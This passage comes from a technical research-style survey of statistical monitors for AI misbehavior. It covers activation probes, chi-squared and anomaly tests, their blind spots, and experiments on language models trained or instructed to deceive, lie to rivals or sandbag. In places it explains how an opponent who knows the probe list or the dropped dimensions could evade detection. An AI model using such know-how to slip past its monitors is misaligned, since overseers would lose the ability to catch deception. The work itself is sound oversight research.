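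Operators may also want to tolerate some drift. If the ordinary average can lie anywhere in a ball of radius R around a baseline, the separation rate for one observation is the larger of 1 and min(d^(1/4), √d/R). Tolerating drift doesn't change the rate for R up to about d^(1/4), which is 8 in 4,096 dimensions. When R reaches 64, a shift of a few standard deviations beyond the ball's edge is enough for detection, because the surface of such a large ball is nearly flat. But misbehavior that moves the activations less than 64 from the baseline stays inside the ball and counts as ordinary.

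The best test also depends on how distance is measured. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) proves that the chi-squared test is no longer optimal when separation is measured by the sum of the absolute shifts in all coordinates. *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models* (2022) constructs tests that match the best possible rate for detecting shifts in only a few coordinates when the coordinates have unequal noise.

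### Real activations

Real coordinates are correlated and differ in variance. The usual remedy is to estimate their covariance matrix from calibration data and rescale the activations so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In 4,096 dimensions, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If it is estimated from 10,000 cases, the squared length of new ordinary cases averages about 6,900 instead of 4,096. That is well above the theoretical cutoff of 4,310, so nearly every ordinary case would raise an alarm. Setting the cutoff on separate ordinary cases corrects the false-positive rate but doesn't restore the lost power.

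Small changes in spread also cause false alarms, as they do for the sum of squares in the previous section. If every coordinate's standard deviation rose by 3%, about 65% of ordinary cases would exceed the cutoff. The chi-squared test is also one-sided. It flags only vectors that are unusually long, and the next section shows that misbehavior does not always make the vector longer.

The number of dimensions that matter may be much smaller than the width of the model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from Llama-3.3-70B on true and false statements and found an effective dimension below 100 in a space of 8,192. Keeping only 100 dimensions would reduce the shift needed from about 20 to 7.3. However, effective dimension measures only the variation in the recorded data, not behavior outside those data. An opponent who knows which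 dimensions the operator dropped can move along one of them.

### A list of candidate directions

An operator can list directions that misbehavior might plausibly take and run a probe along each, instead of measuring the length of the whole vector. The operator then raises an alarm if any probe's score is extremely high or low. With M probes there are 2M tails, each of which could produce a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction gives each tail a false-positive rate of α/(2M), which keeps the overall rate at or below α even if the probes are correlated.

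For 20 probes at α = 1%, each tail gets 0.025% and the cutoff is 3.48. Adding 0.84 for 80% power gives a needed shift of 4.3. With 100 probes, the needed shift rises only to 4.7, because the normal curve falls off so steeply that a much smaller tail needs only a slightly higher cutoff. Checking both signs instead of one also adds little, raising the needed shift for 20 probes from 4.1 to 4.3.

These figures apply when the shift points exactly along one of the probes. The list does much worse when the shift points between them. For probes at right angles to each other, the table compares the list with the chi-squared test on the subspace they span.

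| Probes | List, shift along one probe | List, shift spread evenly over all | Chi-squared test, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 17.5 | 7.3 |
| 4,096 | 5.6 | 87 | 17.2 |

In 4,096 dimensions, testing a list of directions works better than the chi-squared test if the shift is spread evenly over fewer than about 30 of the listed directions. If an opponent knows the list, the chi-squared test is the better choice, because the opponent can choose a direction between the listed ones. Without an opponent, the choice depends on how much the operator trusts the list.

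The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when probes overlap, as deception probes often do. The operator can avoid this by recording the most extreme standardized score among all the probes for each ordinary case, then setting a single cutoff at the highest 1% of these scores. By the calibration formula given earlier, 95% confidence requires at least 299 ordinary cases, regardless of the number of probes.

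### Janssen's theorem

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proves that every omnibus test is sensitive to only a limited set of directions in a space with infinitely many dimensions, such as the space of all the ways a distribution can differ from a given one. For any test with false-positive rate α, any maximum shift length and any small margin, there is a finite-dimensional subspace such that, for every shift up to that length at right angles to it, the test's power stays within that margin of α, the rate that random alarms would achieve.

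The proof rests on a fixed budget. For shifts in directions at right angles, the likelihood ratios are independent of each other under ordinary behavior. A test's excess power in each direction is the covariance between its alarms and that direction's ratio, and a test that raises an alarm 1% of the time has only a variance of 0.0099 to divide among them all. For shifts of length δ this gives

Σ (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(δ²) − 1),

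where the sum runs over the directions.

The limit on the number of directions is tight for small shifts and very loose for large ones. At α = 1%, a test can have 20% power against a shift of 2 in at most 14 directions at right angles to each other. The limit is about 2,200 directions for a shift of 3 and 2.4 million for a shift of 4. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the theorem therefore rules out 20% power along every axis for shifts of 2 and 3 but allows it for a shift of 4. The list of 4,096 probes reaches about 24% power along each axis at a shift of 4. Its power is low when a shift of the same size is spread over many axes, because covering every direction between the axes is harder than covering the axes themselves.

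Activations have a finite number of dimensions, so for a monitor the useful part of the theorem is the budget, not the statement that a test has "good power only in a finite number of directions". The theorem also applies only to shifts up to a given length. Janssen notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of a batch of scores with the ordinary one, detects any fixed difference if the batch is large enough. With more data, the shifts that a test overlooks become smaller, but the test is still more sensitive to some barely detectable shifts than to others. The theorem doesn't address whether misbehavior takes the neglected directions.

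An operator who uses an omnibus test still has to choose which departures to look for. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, is mainly sensitive to differences around the median, and one direction dominates all the others. An operator who ran it on a week of suspicion scores would be looking mostly for a general rise or fall, and could miss a few extreme cases in the tail. Janssen advises statisticians to learn which departures their tests favor, and to choose tests by the departures that matter most in the application. The later paper *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (Janssen, 2003) finds the same d^(1/4) growth for maximin tests and adds that no adaptive test, which uses the data to decide where to look, is superior overall.

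### Counting the directions of deception

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports results that bear on how many directions a deception monitor would need to check, though they may not settle the question. The researchers asked models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for either a right or a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, then trained linear probes on the activations at the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes' accuracy was close to chance for the smallest models, about 80% for ordinary models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and above 90% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

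They then counted directions by iterative nullspace projection. They trained a probe, removed its direction from all the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. The count ranged from about 20 in Qwen 3B to nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

If deception could move activations anywhere in a subspace of that size, the chi-squared test would need a shift of 5.3 to 7.3. But the erasure count doesn't measure the size of such a subspace. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that changing the coordinates can change the count even when the concept stays the same. Their example has a signal S, whose sign is the label, and unrelated noise N. If the coordinates are S and N, the first probe finds S, and removing it leaves only noise, so the count is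 one. If the coordinates are instead S + N and N, the best probe subtracts the second from the first and again recovers S exactly. But removing that direction leaves the one at right angles to it, which carries S + 2N. This still predicts the sign of S about 65% of the time, so the procedure finds a second direction even though the first carries all the information.

In a simulated eight-dimensional space where two directions carried the concept, the procedure counted two directions when the coordinates were unstretched and eight in every stretched version. Jin and colleagues criticize a study of video models, but their criticism applies equally to Boxo and colleagues' count, because correlated coordinates are normal in language models.

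Another reason not to read the count as a list of ways to deceive is that all the probes in one model predicted the same label on the same kind of task. If 100 directions each reveal that a model is arguing for a wrong answer, a monitor for that behavior needs only one of them. But a different kind of deception might use none of the 100. Boxo and colleagues also caution that asking a model for an incorrect argument may not produce true deception.

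Ying and colleagues found some directions that separate true from false across many domains and others that work in only one. A probe trained on all their domains did well on each, so a single direction can cover a varied list of known behaviors, but finding that direction required labeled examples from every domain.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They searched the 100 main axes of variation in the training data and found sets of 8 to 15 axes on which a probe trained only on role-playing transferred well. The AUROC was 0.929 on insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, compared with 0.706 and 0.606 using the full activations.

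In theory, knowing such a 15-dimensional subspace reduces the shift that a chi-squared test needs from 7.3 to 5.0. But the search used labeled examples of the new behavior to choose the axes. When a language model chose them using only descriptions of the training data, the AUROC was still 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Each new kind of deception may well have a small subspace that the operator cannot identify in advance.

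### Probes for particular kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested the list approach most directly. They first trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the factual sentences, the layer and the tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, the prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%, leaving 23.6% unexplained. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. The prompts determine which direction a probe measures, so most of the variance in this experiment came from the choice of direction.

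They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, forgery and partial truth, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Single best probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best of the kind-specific probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain came on the MASK known facts dataset, in which models lie about world knowledge under pressure. A probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from the generic probe's 0.374 to 0.697. Reversing the generic probe's score alone would have given 0.626, so most of the gain came from correcting the sign.

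The researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, so even if all 16 probes were equally good, the best would look better by luck. One dataset, AI Liar, has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive cases, so an AUROC near 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.07. If the errors were independent, the highest of 16 such results would be about 0.13 too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the probes' scores are correlated and most of the datasets are larger, but it could still account for a good part of the difference between 0.721 and 0.797.

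Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that they made the choice with hindsight, and they offer two checks. In the first, they split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of the splits, compared with 6% by chance. The ranking of probes is therefore partly real, but this method still needs labeled examples from the dataset.

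The second check is closer to real monitoring. The researchers generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, using different wording from the training prompts, and specified in advance which probe should do best on each. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe for 12. This is decent evidence that matching works when the operator knows the kind of deception. But the model in these datasets was again following an instruction to deceive, so the test doesn't show that matching would work for a model that deceives without being told to. On several datasets, many of the probes did well, which suggests that they partly detect a shared signal.

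The correlations between the probes also suggest that the 16 named behaviors may cover only about four directions. Six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave nearly interchangeable scores. The 16 probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeit evidence.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations define the deception that worries them and choose a matching probe, and they suggest combining several probes to cover more kinds. Combining probes can reduce power, which an average AUROC doesn't show. In the normal-shift model, an AUROC of 0.797 corresponds to a shift of about 1.2, and a probe the operator knows is the right one has about 12% power at α = 1%. The generic probe, with an AUROC of 0.689, has 5% power. If the operator instead runs all 16 probes with a corrected cutoff and only the matching one responds, power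 falls to about 3%, below that of the generic probe. With one probe from each of the four groups, it would be about 6%.

Stronger probes keep much more of their power after the correction. Probes trained on labeled examples from the same dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, which corresponds to a shift of about 3.5. At that shift, a single matching probe has 87% power, and a list of 16 has about 60%. A long list is therefore practical when each probe is very good at detecting its own kind of deception, but so far, building such probes has required examples of that deception.

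## Anomaly scores that rank misbehavior backwards

An anomaly score, such as the squared length in the chi-squared test, measures how unusual a case is compared with a set of ordinary reference cases. Operators like such scores because they can build one without examples of misbehavior. But the usual alarm still assumes a direction, since it goes off when a case lies far from the reference or has a low probability density under a model fitted to the reference. Misbehaving cases that lie closer than ordinary ones, or have a higher density, get the lowest scores.

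Most of the evidence comes from experiments that use abnormal inputs as a stand-in for misbehavior, and no model in these experiments actually misbehaves. Researchers treat one kind of text or image as ordinary and another kind, such as toxic messages or ironic tweets, as abnormal, or "out-of-distribution". They then check whether the abnormal kind gets higher anomaly scores.

### The empty center

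In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the squared length of a sample averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Samples therefore lie about 31.6 from the center, and 99% of them lie between 29.8 and 33.5. The density is highest at the center, about e^500 times the density at a typical sample, but the chance that a sample falls within 25 of the center is below one in 10^20.

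This happens because the density at distance r is proportional to e^(−r²/2), but the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows like r^999. Their product peaks at r = √999, or about 31.6. A case at the exact center would therefore get the least anomalous score possible, although ordinary behavior would never produce it.

Suppose misbehavior multiplies every coordinate by 0.9, as might happen if a model followed a fixed script and its activations varied less than usual. The typical length falls to 28.5. The AUROC of the distance from the center is about 0.0005, and an alarm that flags only unusually long vectors almost never goes off. A two-sided alarm at α = 1%, which flags vectors that are unusually short or unusually long, catches 98% of these cases.

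### Typicality

This problem became well known through image models. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses Glow, a model that can compute the density of any image. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Glow gives photographs of house numbers (SVHN) a higher density than its own training images. Yet Glow never produces house numbers when researchers sample from it.

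Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the house numbers resemble the center of the normal distribution, which has high density but lies outside the typical set, the region where samples usually fall. Their typicality test averages −log p(x) over a batch of images and flags the batch if the result is too far above or below the training average. They set the cutoff using batches of held-out ordinary images. For the standard normal distribution, −log p(x) is half the squared length plus a constant, so this is the two-sided test on length.

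With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches of them, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It failed when the training images and the other images had similar densities. When PixelCNN, another image model, was trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of 25-image batches of letters. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the average density of CIFAR-10 images was even closer to the training average than the average density of new faces was.

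A monitor often has to judge a single case. In the normal-shift model, the AUROC of a two-sided score is A² + (1 − A)², where A is the one-sided AUROC. If X is the score of a misbehaving case and Y the score of an ordinary one, |X| exceeds |Y| exactly when X − Y and X + Y have the same sign. These two quantities are independent and each is positive with probability A, so both are positive with probability A² and both are negative with probability (1 − A)².

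*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) measured both versions on single images. The table shows the results for one type of model and the formula's prediction.

| Ordinary images | Abnormal images | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
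| Faces | House numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The two-sided score corrects strong reversals but performs somewhat worse where the one-sided score already worked. It helps little with a weak reversal like the one in the last row, where flipping the sign would have given 0.72. The formula fits well except for CIFAR-10 images compared with faces, probably because the CIFAR-10 densities are more spread out.

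Wang and colleagues also describe abnormal cases that a typicality test can never detect. In these cases, the first two coordinates are a random point on a circle of radius √2, and every later pair repeats the first. The squared length is then exactly the number of dimensions, which is as typical as possible, although the repetition is obvious to anyone looking for it. Their proposed test for correlations between coordinates had the best average rank in their experiments, but it did worse than the two-sided score at separating house numbers from TinyImageNet (0.62 against 0.93).

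Researchers disagree about why abnormal images get high densities. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath rejected the typical-set explanation in 2021 and blamed errors in the fitted model. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes that simple images occupy regions with few effective dimensions, where the density can be high but the total probability small. Its detector checks both the density and an estimate of the local dimension. Fitting errors can't fully explain the reversal, because Wang and colleagues also saw it with a plain multivariate normal distribution fitted to pixels, which had an AUROC of 0.02 for house numbers against CIFAR-10.

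### Density depends on the units

Even a perfect density model doesn't determine which cases are abnormal, because changing the scale of measurement can reverse their ranking without changing their probabilities. Suppose the length of a model's reasoning follows an exponential distribution. Measured in tokens, the density is highest at zero, and a reply with 1% of the average length is about 147 times as dense as one with five times the average. On a logarithmic scale, the density peaks at the average length, and the longer reply is 3.4 times as dense as the shorter one.

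*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a suitable invertible change of coordinates can give the cases almost any ranking by density. It can also make the density equal everywhere, for instance by replacing each score with its percentile. Neither a density test nor a typicality test can then single out any case. An operator who uses density therefore has to justify the choice of coordinates, and more data cannot provide that justification.

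The likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma avoids this problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang, 2022) argues that a ratio between two distributions is the principled score and that successful methods differ mainly in how they construct the second distribution. But the second distribution is an assumption about what abnormal cases look like. Wang and colleagues tested a ratio using a generic image compressor as the second distribution. It raised the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 from 0.16 to 0.86, but reached only 0.39 for CIFAR-10 images against TinyImageNet.

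### Toxic and ironic text that scores as ordinary

In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) looked for reversals in language models. The main experiments use Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They describe each input text by nine numbers that summarize how its activations change from layer to layer, such as how much the activations turn between neighboring layers and how the variation between tokens grows with depth. Saghir chose the nine from 21 candidates because together they separated the classes on development data.

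The anomaly score is a text's distance from the average of 200 to 250 ordinary texts, scaled by their covariance. A larger distance counts as more abnormal. The four initial tasks covered toxic messages to chatbots (ToxicChat), jailbreak prompts, hateful tweets (HateSpeech) and spam text messages.

The average spam message was 2.3 times as long as the average ordinary one, so a score could separate the two largely by length. To control for this, Saghir sorted the texts into bins by token count and drew equal numbers of ordinary and abnormal texts from each bin. After this matching, the AUROC of one existing score, adapted from a method for detecting hallucinations, fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam. Only 30% of the spam data remained after matching, so the change in the sample could also have contributed to the drop.

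Matching texts by length did not remove the reversals in the distance score. On held-out matched texts, the score's AUROC was 0.742 for spam and 0.657 for jailbreaks, but 0.457 for ToxicChat and 0.444 for HateSpeech. The nine features were still informative, since a linear classifier trained on them with labeled examples reached 0.656 on ToxicChat and 0.644 on HateSpeech.

The 95% interval for HateSpeech, 0.405 to 0.492, excludes chance, but the one for ToxicChat doesn't. Saghir had also designed the features using these four tasks, so the more convincing evidence comes from two tests with methods fixed before the test texts were processed:

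- On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, the AUROC was 0.467 (0.448 to 0.487), with 872 matched comments in each class. An earlier validation run had given 0.478, with an interval that included 0.5.
- On tweets labeled as ironic or not, it was 0.435 (0.396 to 0.474), with 310 in each class. A classifier trained on labeled tweets reached 0.614.

Saghir had earlier run ten evaluations with the same kind of score, and none showed a significant reversal. Five AUROCs were clearly above 0.5 and five were inconclusive. Two of the inconclusive evaluations involved offensive or toxic text and had estimates of 0.477 and 0.460, so small reversals remain possible there.

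The direction also depends on which anomaly score the operator picks. Saghir compared several scores on the same development texts. In the table, perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the text, and neighbor distance is the average distance from the text's final-layer activations to those of the ten nearest ordinary texts.

| Task | Perplexity | Neighbor distance | Distance on the nine features |
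|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.591 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
| HateSpeech | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.398 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.760 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Spam | 0.298 | 0.925 | 0.867 |

Spam is easy for the model to predict but far from ordinary messages, while toxic messages are somewhat harder to predict and unusually close to ordinary ones. Perplexity fails on spam, but neighbor distance and the nine-feature distance work there. Each of the three scores is reversed on at least one task, so an operator couldn't fix the problem by choosing one of them.

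### How a group can be farther away and still score lower

Suppose two ordinary cases have scores of −3 and 3, and two abnormal cases have scores of 1 and 2. The abnormal mean, 1.5, is farther from the reference point of 0 than the ordinary mean, which is 0. But each abnormal case is closer to 0 than either ordinary case, so using distance from 0 as the anomaly score gives an AUROC of 0.

The general rule comes from splitting the mean squared distance. Let z be a case from some group, ν the group's center and μ the reference center. Then z − μ = (z − ν) + (ν − μ), and squaring gives

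|z − μ|² = |z − ν|² + 2(z − ν)·(ν − μ) + |ν − μ|².

The average of z − ν over the group is zero, so the middle term disappears. The mean squared distance is therefore the squared distance between the centers plus the group's spread around its own center. In the example, this is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 for the abnormal group and 0 + 9 = 9 for the ordinary group. The same split works for Saghir's scaled distance and doesn't require a normal distribution.

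The table shows the difference between abnormal and ordinary texts in each term, on the length-matched test data.

| Task | Center term | Spread term | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 | 0.457 |
| HateSpeech | +0.38 | −2.08 | −1.69 | 0.444 |
| Civil Comments | +0.18 | −0.53 | −0.35 | 0.467 |
| Irony | +0.27 | −1.75 | −1.48 | 0.435 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 | 0.657 |
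| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 | 0.742 |

In every task, the center of the abnormal texts is farther from the reference than the center of the normal texts. The ranking reverses where the abnormal texts are also more alike and their smaller spread outweighs the extra distance. For HateSpeech, the reported figures imply a spread of about 10.2 for ordinary tweets and 8.1 for hateful ones.

The effect could be much stronger with full activation vectors, because the spread term adds up over all dimensions while the center term depends only on the length of the shift. A shift of 5 standard deviations adds 25 to the mean squared distance, but in 4,096 dimensions, a 0.3% decrease in every coordinate's standard deviation cancels that increase. A probe along the right direction would still detect nearly all of these cases.

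To test whether spread causes the reversals, Saghir moved each abnormal point away from or toward its group's center until both groups had the same spread. This raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on ToxicChat. On spam, where the abnormal group had been wider, it lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. On Civil Comments, the AUROC rose only to 0.488, although toxic comments now had the larger mean squared distance. AUROC depends on comparisons between individual cases, so a group with a larger mean can still rank lower more often. Operators can't use this adjustment as a fix because it requires labels and changes the features without changing any text. It also doesn't explain why toxic and ironic texts each vary less than normal ones, which might reflect how people collected them.

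### What a second tail would recover

Reversing the HateSpeech score gives an AUROC of 0.556, which corresponds to a shift of only 0.2 in the normal-shift model. At α = 1%, an alarm on large distances would catch 0.6% of hateful tweets, an alarm on small distances 1.7%, and a two-sided alarm about 1.1%, compared with 1% for random alarms. The formula above gives a two-sided AUROC of 0.506.

Saghir tried something close to a two-sided alarm, a method that estimates how common each distance is among ordinary texts and flags texts with rare distances. Using slightly different feature sets, this method raised the AUROC from 0.406 to 0.494 on HateSpeech and from 0.468 to 0.502 on Civil Comments, which removed most of the reversal but left the score near chance. It lowered the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.691 on spam and from 0.748 to 0.666 on jailbreaks, where the original score had worked.

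The sign is a minor part of the problem here, because these nine features carry little information about a single tweet. Even the classifier trained on labeled tweets, with its AUROC of 0.644, would catch only about 4% of hateful tweets at α = 1%.

A test on a group's spread could do better if abnormal cases arrive together, for example from one account. The operator would measure a batch's spread around its own center and raise an alarm if it were unusually large or small. Saghir's interval for the irony result implies that one tweet's contribution to the spread has a standard deviation of about 4.7, compared with a difference of 1.75 between the groups. A two-sided test at α = 1% would then need about 80 ironic tweets for 80% power. Using the distance from the reference center instead would take about 110, because the ironic tweets' center is farther away, which partly offsets their tighter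 spread. Averaging the scores of the classifier trained on ironic examples would take about 60, so the spread test comes fairly close without needing such examples.

The estimate assumes that every tweet in the batch is ironic. If only half are, the batch has to be about four times as large. A more serious problem is that one person's ordinary tweets are probably more alike than tweets by different people, so a batch from a single account would look suspiciously tight even if none of its tweets were ironic. The operator would have to calibrate on ordinary batches of the same kind. A spread test also can't identify which case in a batch is abnormal or detect a single act of sabotage.

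### What learning theory rules out

Better features or scoring methods might avoid these reversals. Theorems about learning from ordinary data alone show how much these improvements can help without further assumptions.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a method that learns from only ordinary cases and must then detect abnormal ones. It defines the problem as learnable if, as the number of ordinary cases grows, the method approaches the best available detector for every abnormal distribution in some allowed set.

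In the normal-shift model, a ranking can reach an AUROC of 0.92 against a shift of +2, and the reverse ranking can reach the same against a shift of −2, but a method can't learn the sign of the shift from ordinary cases. A two-sided ranking gets 0.86 against both shifts, and no ranking can guarantee a higher AUROC across the two, however much ordinary data the method has.

Fang and colleagues prove that if any abnormal distribution is allowed, the problem is not learnable for AUROC whenever the method can choose between two rankings that put some pair of cases in opposite orders. They prove a similar result for error rates. Learning fails because the ordinary and abnormal distributions can overlap, so some cases could belong to either.

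Normal and abnormal inputs can overlap in a model's features because the model never learned to represent the relevant difference. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance in its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, because the features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily. They also found that keeping only the most relevant feature directions raised the AUROC of larger classifiers by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the abnormal images, and the best directions for one set of abnormal images made detection worse on others.

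Fang and colleagues show that the problem can remain unlearnable even when ordinary and abnormal cases never overlap, if the method chooses from a set of detectors of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend this to methods that may use any detector. A finite sample of ordinary cases always leaves gaps where both ordinary and abnormal cases could lie. A method that flags everything in the gaps raises too many false alarms, but it can miss all the misbehavior if it flags nothing there.

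Further assumptions restore a guarantee. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish problems that a method can solve eventually from those where we can also know in advance how many ordinary cases it needs. All the rows below assume no overlap.

| Additional assumption | Solvable eventually | Sample size known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of at least τ between ordinary and abnormal cases | Yes | If the ordinary region has a known maximum width |
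| The ordinary or the abnormal density changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | If the ordinary region has a known maximum width |
| The ordinary region is convex and its distribution has a density | Yes | No |

Another sufficient condition, from Fang and colleagues, is that the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough. Texts of limited length meet the first requirement, but there are far too many of them for this to help in practice.

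These theorems are about guarantees that hold for every allowed abnormal distribution, so they don't imply that a particular monitor will fail on a particular kind of misbehavior. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data happen to satisfy assumptions like those in the table.

The gap assumption is the easiest to turn into a monitor. The operator draws a ball of radius τ around every ordinary case on record and flags anything outside all the balls. Under the assumption, no abnormal case can lie inside a ball, so the monitor catches every abnormal case. False alarms become rarer as the record grows, but the record may have to be very large. Covering a nine-dimensional cube 10τ wide takes at least 300 million balls, although ordinary cases may occupy only a small part of the cube.

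This monitor relies on the assumed gap, raising an alarm only when the nearest ordinary case is far away. Saghir's irony data don't fit that assumption. Scoring tweets by their average distance to the ten nearest recorded ordinary tweets gave an AUROC of 0.415, so ironic tweets tended to lie closer to the recorded tweets than new ordinary tweets did.

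## How training labels can give a probe the wrong sign

Unlike an anomaly score, a probe gets its direction from training labels, but several properties may fit the same labels. If two of these properties agree on every training example but disagree in cases where the model lies, a probe can classify every training example correctly and still rank those cases backwards.

### An ally and a rival

Jayabahu studied this problem with a game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, each prompt assigns a random letter to each value, and the model answers with one letter, so no letter always means 1.

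Every trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is what the rules require the model to say.

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that reads the true bit but trains it only on ally trials because known lies are scarce. The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical on every ally trial, so training a probe to predict either one produces the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. Ally trials can't show which of the two properties the probe measures, however many are collected.

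Rival trials would show it, because there the two properties are opposites. Let S₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and S₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. As a truth probe, it should score the first trial higher, so its AUROC is

P(S₁ > S₀) + ½P(S₁ = S₀).

As a probe for the prescribed answer, it should score the second trial higher, because the prescribed answer is 1 when the bit is 0. Its AUROC is then

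P(S₀ > S₁) + ½P(S₁ = S₀).

On rival trials, a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer sum to one, because one score must be higher or the two must tie. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any score. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on these trials therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 as a probe for the prescribed answer.

The identity shows that the 0.1 can be explained by a probe that tracked the prescribed answer from the start. A researcher who sees only the 0.1 might instead conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

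### Reversed probes and readable bits

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every trial. The probes read the activations in the final layer, just before the model answers. Over three training runs, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. With about 150 test trials split evenly between the two bit values, this is equivalent to ranking roughly 34 of 5,600 pairs of trials with opposite bits correctly. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

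The table shows this result with some of the others. "Mixed" means that the probe's training data included both roles.

| Model | Lies to rivals | AUROC, ally-fitted | AUROC, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, only instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
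| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the mixed probe's direction and the ally-fitted probe's direction in the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59. The mixed probe is therefore not the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, which would give a cosine of −1.

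The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples (700 instead of 350), and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. The results show that a linear probe can still recover the true bit, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels.

In the last two rows, the ally-fitted probe did not reverse. These models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, so they lied about half the time by coincidence. One possible explanation is that the ally-fitted probe partly follows the answer the model is about to give. If that answer is always the same, it can't affect how the probe ranks rival trials, so the ranking depends on whatever the probe detects about the true bit. Jayabahu doesn't report how the probe scores trials where the model's answer differs from the prescribed one, which would test this explanation.

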